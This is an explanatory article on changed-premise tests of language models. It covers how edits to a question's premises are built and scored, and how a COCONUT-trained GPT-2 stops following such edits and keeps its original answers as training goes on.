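# When a question's premise is changed: why language models follow the edit or keep their original answer

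## What a changed premise tests

A changed-premise test checks whether a language model's answer depends on what the question states. A researcher takes a question with a known correct answer, changes a statement the answer depends on so that a different answer becomes correct, and gives both versions to the same model. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Training shapes its behaviour by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, to fit a large body of example text.

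Made-up words give the simplest case:

> Every dax is a wug. Every wug is a fep. Tom is a dax. Is Tom a fep or a zup?

In the original question, Tom is a dax, every dax is a wug, and every wug is a fep, so the correct answer, called the original answer, is fep. The edited question replaces "Every wug is a fep" with "Every wug is a zup" and keeps everything else, including the query at the end. Tom is still a wug, but nothing in the text makes him a fep any more, so the edited answer is zup.

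Suppose a model gets the original question right. Its reply to the edited question then puts the pair in one of these rows:

| Reply to the original question | Reply to the edited question | Name |
|---|---|---|
| fep | zup | following |
| fep | fep | retention |
| fep | anything else, such as "wug" | another answer |

The last row separates confusion from retention. A model that replies "wug" to the edited question (true of Tom, though not one of the choices) is wrong, but it has not repeated its earlier answer. Counting only right and wrong replies would not distinguish these two failures.

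"Original answer" means the correct answer to the unedited question, whether or not the model saw that question in training. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) edited questions of this form from a test set separate from the training questions. For many of these questions, the small models they had trained still gave the original answer to both versions. Under one training method, this became more common while accuracy on the original questions rose.

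### Why accuracy on the original questions cannot settle it

Two imaginary models answer a hundred questions about daxes and wugs. One works through the premises. The other picks whichever option the query names first, so it answers "fep" when asked whether something is "a fep or a zup". Both score 100 out of 100, because the question writer always put the correct answer first. A hundred more questions from the same writer would not distinguish the models, because they would have the same pattern. Changing the premises so that the second option becomes correct, while keeping the query's wording, does distinguish them. The first model still scores 100, and the second drops to zero.

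The quirk is a shortcut, a feature of the input that lets a model predict the answer in the training data without the reasoning the task calls for. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the word for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. They suspect that all learning systems, including biological ones, are prone to such rules.

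Following an edit does not prove that a model is reasoning, either. In both versions of the question about Tom, the correct answer is the only candidate the premises mention, so a model could follow the edit just by matching words. Saparov and He (2022) generated a large set of questions from similar chains of category statements in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, and added distractor sentences to prevent such guesses.

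### Training, written steps and stored knowledge

Training usually goes through the data more than once, and each complete pass is called an epoch. Researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Asking every checkpoint the same pairs of questions shows when the model begins to follow the edited premise and when that tendency fades. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already has its general abilities, usually on a smaller set of examples for one task.

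A model can answer directly, or it can first write a chain of thought, a series of steps leading to the answer, such as "Tom is a dax, every dax is a wug, Tom is a wug." When the answer is wrong, researchers can inspect these steps. Saparov and He translated each step into formal logic and checked whether it followed from what came before.

Stored knowledge is what the model holds in its weights, as opposed to what is in the prompt, the text it is given. The question uses made-up words so that a model can't answer it from stored knowledge. If the question had begun "Every cat is a mammal", a model could answer it from general knowledge without reading the premise, and an edit to "Every cat is a reptile" would contradict that knowledge. In *MatheMagic* (2025), a benchmark whose prompts demonstrate altered rules of arithmetic, models went back to ordinary arithmetic more often than chance would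 explain, and the less capable ones kept doing so even after many examples of the new rule. With daxes and wugs there is, as Saparov and He put it, "nothing to retrieve from". They found that GPT-3 and InstructGPT, two early OpenAI models, could still carry out single deductions about invented categories. The same models made mistakes much less often when the categories were real and the statements true, so stored knowledge helped them when it agreed with the prompt.

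### Three meanings of "memorised"

Calling a retained answer "memorised" can mean quite different things, and we cannot tell from the answer alone which one applies.

In item recall, the model reproduces the stored answer to a particular problem. This is close to the usual technical meaning of memorisation, which *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) defines as the tendency to generate exact copies of training samples. The standard test gives a model the opening of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest word for word. But that test can miss a stored answer. *FictionalQA* (2025) separates verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, where the model reproduces the content in other words, and reports that models very often learn facts without memorising any document that contains them. So a model may have the answer to a well-known problem in its weights but be unable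 to recite the problem.

In template recall, a model applies a stored solution method to a problem that the method no longer fits. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had mathematically trained annotators make small changes to 279 hard competition problems so that the original method would fail. In one original problem, ten people sit around a round table, three of them are picked at random to give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. Of the 120 ways to pick three people, 10 give consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the edited version, the three present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first presenter was sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second presenter must then be the middle of three neighbours, which happens in a third of the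 orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since superseded, wrote that the new condition just means all three sit consecutively, and answered 1/12.

Huang and colleagues count this as memorisation, and the model's written steps do follow the old method. But a careless reader who had never seen the problem could make the same mistake. This outcome was also not typical. The model was right in 10 of 20 attempts, and the researchers attributed three of the 10 errors to memorisation.

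The remaining meaning is a learned shortcut that works on questions the model has never seen. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on short chains of arithmetic, such as a = 1 + 2, b = a + 4, c = b + 5, and asked for the last value with no written steps. When the statements always came in the order of calculation, the model learned to compute one step after another, and it solved 99% of problems that were a step longer than any in its training data. When the researchers shuffled the statements, it learned to combine the numbers directly and skip the variables. This works for addition, since 1, 2, 4 and 5 make 12 in any order, but it fails when a variable comes after a minus sign, as in b = 4 − a. Remembering particular problems can hardly explain the high scores on the easy cases,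 because the researchers had removed test problems that shared more than their first step with a training problem.

In practice, these meanings differ in what the training data must have contained. Item recall needs the problem itself, or at least its answer. Template recall needs problems of the same type, solved the same way. A shortcut needs only a regularity that holds across the training questions. Even when the question is new, a model that relies on a shortcut will keep its original answer as long as the edit leaves that regularity in place.

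### Where the method comes from

The changed-premise test grew out of work on text classifiers. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite existing examples so that a different label became correct, without making unnecessary changes. One of the two tasks was natural language inference, in which each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one part of the study, workers could edit only the premise. For example, the premise "An Indian man standing on the bank of a river" leaves open the hypothesis "He is fishing". A worker added "with only a camera" to the premise, which changed the label to contradiction. For each original pair, workers wrote two new premises, one for each of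 the other labels. Other workers then checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

They fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model widely used at the time, on about 1,700 of the original pairs. It correctly labelled 72.2% of the original test pairs and 39.7% of the pairs with a revised premise. Fine-tuning on half a million original pairs, roughly three hundred times as many, raised the scores to 90.4% and 54.3%, but the gap between them widened slightly, from 32.5 to 36.1 percentage points.

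Part of the explanation comes from a simpler network that was trained and tested on hypotheses without their premises. It still labeled 69.0% of the original test pairs correctly, about twice the score from always choosing the most common label, evidently because the people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in the wording. On the revised premises its accuracy was 15.4%, far worse than guessing. Because the network doesn't receive the premise, it keeps its original label when the premise changes, even on test questions for which it has no stored answer. That label is wrong for both revisions if it was right for the original pair, and right for exactly one of the two if it was wrong for the original. Its expected accuracy on the revisions is therefore half of the remaining 31%, or 15.5%, almost exactly the measured result.

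Kaushik and colleagues wanted the edited examples for training as well as testing, hence "augmented data". When they mixed revised pairs into the training set while keeping its size at about 8,300 pairs, BERT's accuracy on revised premises rose from 44.6% to 64.6%, and its accuracy on the originals fell by about four points. It seems unlikely that BERT had only learned to recognise edited pairs, although the same crowdsourcing effort produced both the training edits and the test edits. When they trained BERT to tell pairs with revised premises from originals, it did no better than always guessing the more common kind.

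A few months later, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed making small label-changing edits a routine part of building a test. Their reason was that datasets have systematic gaps. In the inference data that Kaushik and colleagues used, for example, the word "cat" almost never appears in an example where the premise implies the hypothesis. A random split puts the same gap in both the training and test data, so the test doesn't penalize a model that treats "cat" as a sign against implication. Because filling every gap is impractical, Gardner and colleagues had experts, usually the people who built the dataset, write a few close variants of individual test items. A test item and its variants form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets all of them right.

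They did this for ten datasets, and the models of the time did worse on the variants in every case. On DROP, a set of questions that require counting and arithmetic over a paragraph, a typical edit changed "shortest" to "longest" or swapped the dates of two events. The model's score fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the variants, and it was fully consistent on 39.0% of the sets. To check whether the variants were simply harder, the researchers answered samples from four of the datasets themselves, with different people writing and answering, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. The largest human drop was on a dataset where the model's score fell by 15.1 points, so difficulty may account for some of the model's drop there but not most of it.

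Gardner and colleagues said that a contrast set can show that a model fails but cannot confirm that it is right in general, since nobody can write out every variant of a question. They also advised against generating the edits automatically, because in most cases a program that could reliably change a question's correct answer would already need to be able to do the task. *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) lists automatic edits that others have made anyway, some using rules that swap one name for another and some using text-generating models. Questions like the one about Tom avoid the difficulty, because after Jin and colleagues rewrite one "Every … is a …" sentence, a short search program works out which answer is now correct.

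### Other meanings of "edit" and "counterfactual"

Researchers often call an edited question "counterfactual" because it supposes something different from the original. Both "edited" and "counterfactual" also have other meanings in language model research.

A changed-premise test changes only the text of the question, not the model's weights. "Editing" often means changing a fact in the weights so that the model answers the same question differently. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) mentions such methods because they proved ineffective on questions that need the changed fact as one of several steps.

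In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) defined the "counterfactual memorisation" of a training document as a model's expected accuracy in predicting its text when the training data include the document, minus the expected accuracy when they don't. To estimate it, they trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, and compared the models that had seen a given document with those that had not. An unusual press release in capital letters scored 0.65. A stock-market notice that followed a common template scored 0.04, since a model could learn nearly all of it from other copies. This measure keeps the text the same and changes the training data. A high score shows that training on a particular document improved the model's predictions of its text, whereas a model can answer "fep" twice about Tom without having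 seen any document about him.

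## How edits are built and answers scored

A low score on edited questions counts against a model only if the edits are sound. If an edit makes the correct answer debatable or a sentence nonsensical, a flaw in the question may explain a wrong reply.

### What makes an edit valid

The edited answer has to be provably correct, which is hard to guarantee in ordinary text. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the American declaration of war in 1917. When the researchers read a sample of passages and marked the answers themselves, they picked the intended answer in 82% of the edited passages and 91% of the unedited ones, so a careful person would also make some of the errors a model makes on such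 a test.

A solver removes most of this doubt. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) translated logic puzzles into formulas, changed one operator at a time (for example, "less than" to "greater than") and ran a solver to find the correct answer to each changed puzzle. In a puzzle about books on a shelf, such a change turns "to the right of" into "to the left of".

The changed formula then has to be turned back into natural English. Thatikonda and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, the new formula and the old sentence and told it to correct the sentence, which kept the style close to the original. They also ruled out some changes in advance because the results would be nonsense. In one of their datasets, for example, "and" often attaches a description to a thing, as in the formula for "The Legend of Zelda is a game", and changing it to "or" would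 not make sense.

Edits should also be small, because a complete rewrite would remove the accidental clues in the original wording along with the premise. Gardner and colleagues wanted those clues to remain, so that a model relying on them would repeat its old answer and be wrong. They also advised against choosing edits based on which ones a particular model fails, since that would bias the test towards that model's quirks.

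Finally, it helps if both versions of a question offer the same candidate answers. Longpre and colleagues used open-ended questions and counted a reply only if it matched an expected answer exactly. They inspected 40 replies that had matched neither the original nor the edited answer and found that eight were variants of one or the other, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros". Offering two fixed candidates avoids most of these errors and lets researchers calculate what a model would score by guessing.

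### ProsQA

The ProsQA dataset, introduced by Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, suits this kind of edit well. They built it to test Coconut, a training method that gradually replaces a model's written steps with hidden numerical states. Each question lists statements about invented categories and ends with a choice between two of them. One example has 23 statements and ends "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" The answer is lempus, because Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus.

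The other twenty statements are distractions. Some start chains from Tom that don't reach the answer. Others are about Davis, who is a shumpus; every shumpus is a rorpus, and every rorpus is a scrompus. Both candidate answers appear in the premises, so a model can't find the right one just by checking which the text mentions, the way it could in the short question about daxes and wugs.

Each question describes a directed graph. Every person or category is a node, and every statement is an edge pointing from its subject to the category it names. The correct answer is the candidate reachable from Tom by following the edges forwards.

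Hao and colleagues start each graph with two unconnected nodes, the person in the query and a second starting point, like Davis in the example. A program then adds nodes one at a time and gives each a random number of incoming edges, about 1.5 on average. With probability 35% the new node cannot descend from the second starting point, with probability 35% it cannot descend from the person in the query, and otherwise it can attach anywhere. This keeps two separate families of similar size, which is meant to prevent shortcuts. The program is more likely to choose deeper nodes as parents, which makes the chains longer.

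Once the graph is complete, nodes with no incoming edges get people's names and the rest get category names. The correct candidate is an end node that descends from the person in the query but not from the second starting point. The wrong candidate is an end node that descends from the second starting point but not from the person. The query lists the two in random order, so a model that always picked the first would be right about half the time.

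The graphs average 23 nodes and 36 edges. The shortest route from the person to the answer averages 3.8 edges, and each graph has an average of 1.6 such shortest routes. The dataset has 17,886 questions for training, 300 for validation (choosing between checkpoints) and 500 for testing.

### Redirecting one edge

Jin and colleagues edit a ProsQA test question as follows:

1. Take the last edge of the correct path and redirect it to the other candidate.
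2. Run a breadth-first search from the person in the query. The search lists everything the person is directly, then everything those categories are, and continues until it finds nothing new. Accept the edit only if the original answer is missing from the list and the other candidate is on it.
3. If the edit fails, look for bridge edges. A bridge edge is one whose removal cuts every route from the person to the original answer. Redirect each bridge edge in turn to the other candidate and repeat the search.
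4. If no edit passes, drop the question.

In the question from the previous section, the correct path runs from Tom to dax to wug to fep. The edit changes the last edge from "Every wug is a fep" to "Every wug is a zup". The search from Tom now finds dax, wug and zup but not fep, so the procedure accepts the edit on the first attempt.

If the original question also included "Every wug is a blick" and "Every blick is a fep", redirecting the last edge would no longer work, because Tom would still be a fep by way of blick. Both routes would pass through "Every dax is a wug", which is a bridge. Changing it to "Every dax is a zup" would make Tom a zup and leave no route from Tom to fep.

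If the two added sentences are instead "Tom is a blick" and "Every blick is a fep", two routes lead from Tom to fep, and they have no "Every" sentence in common. Cutting either route leaves the other, so the procedure has to drop the question.

Of the 500 test questions, 335 passed with the last edge and 70 more with a bridge edge, which gives 405 pairs. The other 95 had redundant routes like those in the third example. Editing two or more sentences could have made them usable, but Jin and colleagues wanted to change only one. They selected questions using only the graph, not any model's answers.

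Most of the 95 dropped questions had short solutions, with 67 taking three steps, 26 taking four and two taking five. The procedure accepted 66.8% of the three-step questions and all 12 six-step questions, so the share of three-step questions falls from 40.4% in the test set to 33.3% in the pairs. Short chains were probably dropped more often because the step count follows the shortest route, and a graph with many routes is more likely to have a short one. A longer chain also has more edges to try. An overall score on the 405 pairs therefore gives long chains somewhat more weight than the test set does.

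### Scoring a pair

A stands for the original answer, B for the edited answer, and O for anything else. Jin and colleagues label each pair with two letters, the first for the reply to the original question and the second for the reply to the edited question.

| Label | Original question | Edited question | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | right | right | following |
| AA | right | wrong | retention |
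| AO | right | wrong | another answer after the edit |
| BA | wrong | wrong | the two answers reversed |
| BB | wrong | right | the edited answer both times |

The remaining labels (BO, OA, OB and OO) cover pairs where the model gave some other answer to the original question, or chose B there and something else afterwards. If each label stands for the number of pairs that have it, and n is the number of all pairs, the scores are:

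- accuracy on the original questions = (AB + AA + AO) / n
- contrast consistency, CC = AB / n
- counterfactual responsiveness, CFR = AB / (AB + AA + AO) = CC / accuracy
- edited accuracy = (AB + BB + OB) / n

These scores can be far apart, even at a single checkpoint. Jin and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, with the Coconut method. At the checkpoint they selected using the validation questions, after 48 epochs, the 405 pairs divided into 65 AB, 326 AA, 5 BA and 9 BB. The model answered 65 + 326 = 391 original questions correctly, or 96.5%. CC was 65/405, or about 0.16, and CFR was 65/391, or about 0.17. Edited accuracy was 74/405, or 18.3%.

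CC and CFR are nearly equal here only because accuracy is so high. After five epochs, the same model answered 218 of the original questions correctly and followed the edit in 172 of those pairs. Its CFR was 0.79, but its CC was only 0.42, because CC cannot exceed accuracy, which was then 53.8%. A low CC can mean that the model ignores edits or just that it is bad at the task.

CFR avoids that ambiguity, but its denominator is the number of original questions answered correctly, so it covers a different set of pairs at each checkpoint. CFR could fall because the model had started to solve harder questions whose edits it couldn't follow, even if it still followed the edits it had followed before. Edited accuracy always covers all 405 pairs, so if it falls as well, the change in the denominator can't fully explain the drop in CFR.

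A model that doesn't use the edited sentence gives the same answer to both questions in a pair, so at most one of its answers is right. Its accuracy on the original and edited ProsQA questions combined is therefore at most 50%. The epoch 48 checkpoint answered 465 of the 810 combined questions correctly, or 57%.

### What guessing would produce

Random guessing is unlikely to explain a CFR far below 0.5. If the model solved the original question properly but was confused by the edited one and picked between the two candidates at random, it would be right about half the time. On 391 pairs, guessing would produce about 196 correct replies to the edited questions, and a result outside the range from 176 to 215 would be unusual, but the model gave only 65 correct replies.

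If the model followed some edits and guessed on the rest, its CFR would be above 0.5, which is further from the actual 0.17 than if it had only guessed. With no "other" answers, a score of 0.17 means something must be pulling the replies towards the original answer. Even if all 65 correct replies were lucky guesses, we would expect only about 65 unlucky ones. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the remaining 261 or so retained answers, which are two thirds of the 391 replies.

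A preference for the first-named candidate would not explain them either. The candidates appear in random order, so a model that chose the first one whenever an edit confused it would still be right about half the time. The retention is therefore systematic, although the number does not show what causes it.

The argument holds only if there are two candidate answers and models rarely give any other. CFR treats all wrong replies the same, so the AA count has to accompany it. Word matching can still raise CFR on some ProsQA questions, despite the distracting statements. In Hao and colleagues' example, changing "Every brimpus is a lempus" to "Every brimpus is a scrompus" removes the word "lempus" from the premises entirely.

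### The memorisation ratio

Many studies of retention use passages that contradict a known fact, and the model can reply with any name it likes. A random guess then almost never hits the edited answer, so there is no useful chance level. Longpre and colleagues dealt with this by counting retained answers directly. They took the questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and measured how often its reply to the edited passage was the original answer (p_o) or the substitute (p_s). The memorisation ratio is

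M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the same ratio on a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI. With a plain prompt, the model gave the original answer to 32.1% of the edited questions and the substitute to 59.0%, so M is 32.1 / (32.1 + 59.0), or 35.2%.

The other 8.9% of replies matched neither answer, and M leaves them out. 1 − CFR includes every reply that fails to give the edited answer, so it is 41.0% if we treat 59.0% as the counterpart of CFR. In terms of the pair labels, M is AA / (AA + AB), and 1 − CFR is (AA + AO) / (AA + AO + AB). The two are equal when there are no AO pairs, as at epoch 48 in the ProsQA run, where both are 83%. At epoch 5, with 30 AO pairs, M was 9% and 1 − CFR was 21%.

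So a low M doesn't mean that a model handles edits well. Longpre and colleagues also tested models that can only copy a span from the passage. These models had a memorisation ratio close to zero because the edit had removed the original answer from the passage. Yet at least 15% of the time, they gave neither the original answer nor the substituted one to a question they had previously got right.

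The two measures can also differ in which questions they include. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly without a passage, to make sure it had the original answer in its weights. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that without such a check, a low ratio may come from a question whose original answer the model never knew. CFR requires only that the model answer the original question correctly with its premises present. A check for stored facts would make no sense for ProsQA, because whether Tom is a lempus depends entirely on the statements in the question.

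### Controls

An edited question differs from the original in both its wording and its correct answer, and either difference might cause an error. A paraphrase changes only the wording, for instance from "Every wug is a fep" to "All wugs are feps". If a model fails on paraphrases as often as on edited questions, sensitivity to wording is enough to explain its failures on the edited questions.

Longpre and colleagues ran a control of this type by replacing an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter". They accepted either name as correct, but the model they tested still gave a different reply at least 15% of the time. Strict matching explains part of this, since 16 of the 40 such replies they inspected were variants of the original answer. Still, some of the "other" answers after a real substitution are probably caused by the name swap itself rather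 than by the contradiction.

Unlike a paraphrase, an answer-preserving edit changes what a premise says, but the correct answer stays the same. It tests whether the model fails whenever the facts of the question change. Jin and colleagues could construct such an edit for 345 of their 405 pairs. For 286 of these, the shortest route to the answer also stayed the same length, so the edited question should be about as hard as the original. At epoch 48, their model still answered nearly all the questions with answer-preserving edits correctly, which rules out a general failure on edited questions.

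Average accuracy on such a control can be misleading, though. Thatikonda and colleagues made answer-preserving changes to FOLIO, a set of first-order logic problems, and gave them to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. After one change, its accuracy moved only from 81.2% to 82.1%, but 16% of its answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The gains and losses almost cancelled out. Some answers will therefore change whatever the edit does, and comparing the same problems before and after shows how many.

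Passing the control isn't evidence that a model has read the edit, because a model that ignores every edit still gets all the answer-preserving ones right if its original answers were right. Jin and colleagues also note that their result is compatible with a specific difficulty in generalising to answer-changing edits. They confirmed that the ProsQA generator could have produced each edited graph, allowing for reordered nodes, but that check doesn't cover how the generator chooses the candidates.

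In every unedited question, only the wrong candidate descends from the second starting point. After an answer-changing edit, the correct candidate descends from both starting points. In Hao and colleagues' example, scrompus becomes the right answer for Tom, while Davis is still a scrompus. A model could conceivably have learned to reject whichever candidate descends from the second starting point. It would then do well on the original questions, and it would pass the answer-preserving control as long as those edits kept the descendants of the two starting points separate. On the answer-changing edits, it would keep its original answer.

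## The shift from following to retention during training

Early in training, the COCONUT model that Jin and colleagues tested on ProsQA followed most edits to the questions it could answer, but by epoch 48 it followed few. To see when this changed, they tested the checkpoint from every epoch on all 405 pairs. They did the same for three other training methods.

### Four training methods

All four methods start from GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and use the same ProsQA training questions. They differ in what comes between the question and the answer.

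In chain-of-thought training, the model learns to write every step before it answers. For the question about Tom, it would learn to write "Tom is a dax. Every dax is a wug. Every wug is a fep." and then the answer, "Tom is a fep." In answer-only training, it learns to write "Tom is a fep." straight after the question.

COCONUT, short for "chain of continuous thought", replaces written steps with latent states. A language model normally turns its last hidden state, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2), into a word and then reads that word as its next input. COCONUT skips the word and feeds the numbers back in directly. Hao and colleagues introduced these latent states gradually, because a model trained with all of them from the start reached only 76.1% on ProsQA, no better than answer-only training. Jin and colleagues kept their schedule:

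- In epochs 1 to 5, the model writes all the steps.
- In epochs 6 to 10, one latent state replaces the first step ("Tom is a dax"), and the model writes the rest.
- Every five epochs, another latent state replaces another step. From epoch 31 there are six, enough for the longest ProsQA questions, and training continues in this form to epoch 50.

The question about Tom takes three steps, so from epoch 16 the model writes only the answer to it. Training scores the model only on the remaining text, so a latent state can contain anything that helps the model predict the later steps and the answer. Hao and colleagues intended this because they thought the model might find a better way than words to represent a step.

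Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, suspected that such a schedule makes a model forget what it learned in earlier stages. Their method, CODI, has no stages and uses six latent states from the first epoch. It relies on self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. As the teacher, the model learns to write the steps and the answer. As the student, it goes from the question through the six latent states to the answer. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

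L = α · L_teacher + β · L_student + γ · L_KD

The first two terms measure errors in the text the model produces in each role. L_KD measures how far the student's hidden states are from the teacher's, averaged over the model's layers, at the last position before the answer (the colon in "The answer is:"). It adjusts only the student's hidden states. The teacher's hidden state at the colon should reflect the steps the teacher has just read, so a student that matches it has, in principle, absorbed the effect of those steps without writing them. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, GPT-2 scored 43.7% with CODI and 44.1% with written steps. Shen and colleagues did not report results on ProsQA, but Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) later trained both COCONUT and CODI on it in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*

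### COCONUT from epoch to epoch

The table gives COCONUT's results at five checkpoints. AB is the number of pairs in which the model followed the edit, and AA is the number in which it kept the original answer.

| Epoch | Latent states | AB | AA | Accuracy on originals | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 172 | 16 | 53.8% | 0.79 |
| 15 | 2 | 220 | 41 | 79.5% | 0.68 |
| 16 | 3 | 128 | 157 | 83.7% | 0.38 |
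| 20 | 3 | 104 | 240 | 90.6% | 0.28 |
| 48 | 6 | 65 | 326 | 96.5% | 0.17 |

Between epochs 5 and 15, the model solved more original questions and followed more edits, and CFR slipped only because accuracy grew faster. Then, in a single epoch, followed edits fell from 220 to 128 and retained answers nearly quadrupled, while accuracy rose by another four points. CFR fell by 30.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 23.8 to 37.1). It fell another 16.7 points in the next epoch and then recovered slightly.

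Over epochs 11 to 20, accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while CFR fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Accuracy on the edited questions also fell, from 60.7% to 27.9%, so the fall in CFR isn't due only to its changing denominator.

Individual pairs also shifted from following to retention. Of the 220 edits that the model followed at epoch 15, it still followed only 41 at epoch 48. It answered 68 of the 220 edited questions correctly at epoch 15 but went back to the original answer at epoch 16, and it gave that answer at epoch 48 too. Far fewer pairs moved in the other direction. Of the 41 pairs with a retained answer at epoch 15, 37 also had one at epoch 48.

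CFR fell each time a latent state replaced another written step. The six falls were 7.7, 2.5, 30.6, 16.5, 7.7 and 3.1 points, though the second and last are small enough to be chance. They total 68 points, slightly more than the net fall of 62 points between epochs 5 and 48, so CFR recovered a little between replacements. It was about 0.12 just after the fourth replacement, lower than at epoch 48.

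The model became more accurate while following fewer edits partly because it stopped giving answers that were not among the choices. At epoch 5, it answered at least one of the two questions with neither candidate in 211 of the 405 pairs. By epoch 48, there were no such pairs. Hao and colleagues describe how a model that writes its steps reaches such answers, either by inventing a statement that isn't in the question or by following a valid chain to a category that the question didn't ask about. A model can avoid these errors without using the premises, by always choosing one of the two candidates. But guessing between them would give an accuracy of only about 50%, so by epoch 48 the model must also have had a very good way of choosing the right candidate on unedited questions.

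### The other three methods

The model that wrote out its steps had a CFR of about 0.7 throughout training. At epoch 30, the checkpoint with the best validation score, it answered 75.6% of the original questions correctly and had a CFR of 0.725 (222 of 306 edits followed).

The answer-only model was slightly more accurate, at 80.2%, but its CFR was 0.003. It solved the original question in about 325 pairs and followed the edit in only one of them, far fewer than guessing would produce.

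A quirk of ProsQA may explain how a model can answer correctly so often yet almost never follow an edit. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, found that the way ProsQA builds its graphs leaves a clue to the answer. The correct candidate tends to have fewer incoming edges, meaning that fewer statements end with its name. They trained small models from scratch on an extended version of the task, then changed one or two statements that were not on the correct path so that they ended in one candidate or the other. The correct answer stayed the same, but the answer-only model's accuracy depended strongly on which candidate had more incoming edges.

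Suppose a model always picks the candidate with fewer incoming edges. Redirecting "Every wug is a fep" to "Every wug is a zup" takes one edge away from fep and gives one to zup. If fep already had fewer edges, the gap widens and the model answers "fep" again. The same happens when the edit redirects a bridge edge earlier in the chain, because zup still gains an edge and fep gains none. On Jin and colleagues' pairs, this rule would give a CFR of exactly zero, whatever the model's accuracy on the originals. Cheng and Zhang did not test Jin and colleagues' models, so this remains a conjecture about the answer-only model, but it fits the numbers well.

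CODI's CFR was near zero from the first epochs, so CODI never shifted from following to retention as COCONUT did, even though both methods use latent states.

However, they are harder to compare than they seem. Shen and colleagues left the last written step out of the teacher's training text because the teacher might copy the answer from it, and its hidden state would then contain little information about the reasoning. Jin and colleagues kept that step, which in ProsQA is a sentence like "Every wug is a fep" that ends with the answer. In their CODI run, they also froze GPT-2's own weights and trained a small set of added ones. They say they did not check their version against CODI's published results, so its low CFR may be partly due to how they adapted it.

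### What the final checkpoint hides

Researchers usually report only the accuracy of one late checkpoint, but on ProsQA, methods with similar accuracy can behave very differently. Hao and colleagues reported 77.5% accuracy for written steps and 76.7% for answer-only training, while in Jin and colleagues' runs the same two methods had CFRs of 0.725 and 0.003. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2 on ProsQA and got 98.0% with COCONUT, 80.0% with CODI and 79.0% with written steps, so on accuracy alone CODI looks like a good substitute for writing the steps out.

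Adding CFR at the final checkpoint would reveal that COCONUT and CODI both mostly ignore the edits, but not that COCONUT followed them earlier in training. Other studies of finished models have the same limitation. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, fine-tuned GPT-2 with COCONUT and found that it scored 99.0% with or without its latent states. When they checked which of the question's categories the model favoured at each latent state, it already favoured the final answer at the start, whereas a model trained to write its steps favoured the next category in the chain until the last step. They concluded that the COCONUT model gets its answer in one pass over the question and then copies it through the latent states.

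That may well be a fair description of the finished model, but Jin and colleagues' epoch 15 checkpoint shows that COCONUT training can produce a model whose answers depend on the premises. Anyone trying to fix the problem can therefore aim to keep the model from losing its ability to follow edits, rather than teach it that ability from scratch, and the checkpoints show where in training to intervene.

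Choosing a checkpoint by its validation score makes the problem worse. The validation questions are unedited, so the score favours late checkpoints and doesn't measure whether the model follows edits. Jin and colleagues selected epoch 48 this way, where COCONUT answered both the original and the edited question correctly in 16% of pairs. At epoch 15, it did so in 54% of pairs, close to the chain-of-thought model's 55%, and it answered 79.5% of the originals correctly, compared with the chain-of-thought model's 75.6%.

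### Repeating the result

Jin and colleagues trained GPT-2 with COCONUT twice more, changing only the random seed (which sets, among other things, the order of the training examples). They stopped these runs at epoch 25. Between epochs 15 and 16, CFR fell by 45 points in one run and 39 in the other, compared with 31 in the original. The averages for each stage were also close across the three runs:

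| Latent states | Epochs | Mean CFR across the three runs | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11–15 | 0.65 to 0.68 | about 77% |
| 3 | 16–20 | 0.26 to 0.31 | about 88% |
| 4 | 21–25 | 0.13 to 0.15 | about 93% |

So the fall was not an accident of one training run.

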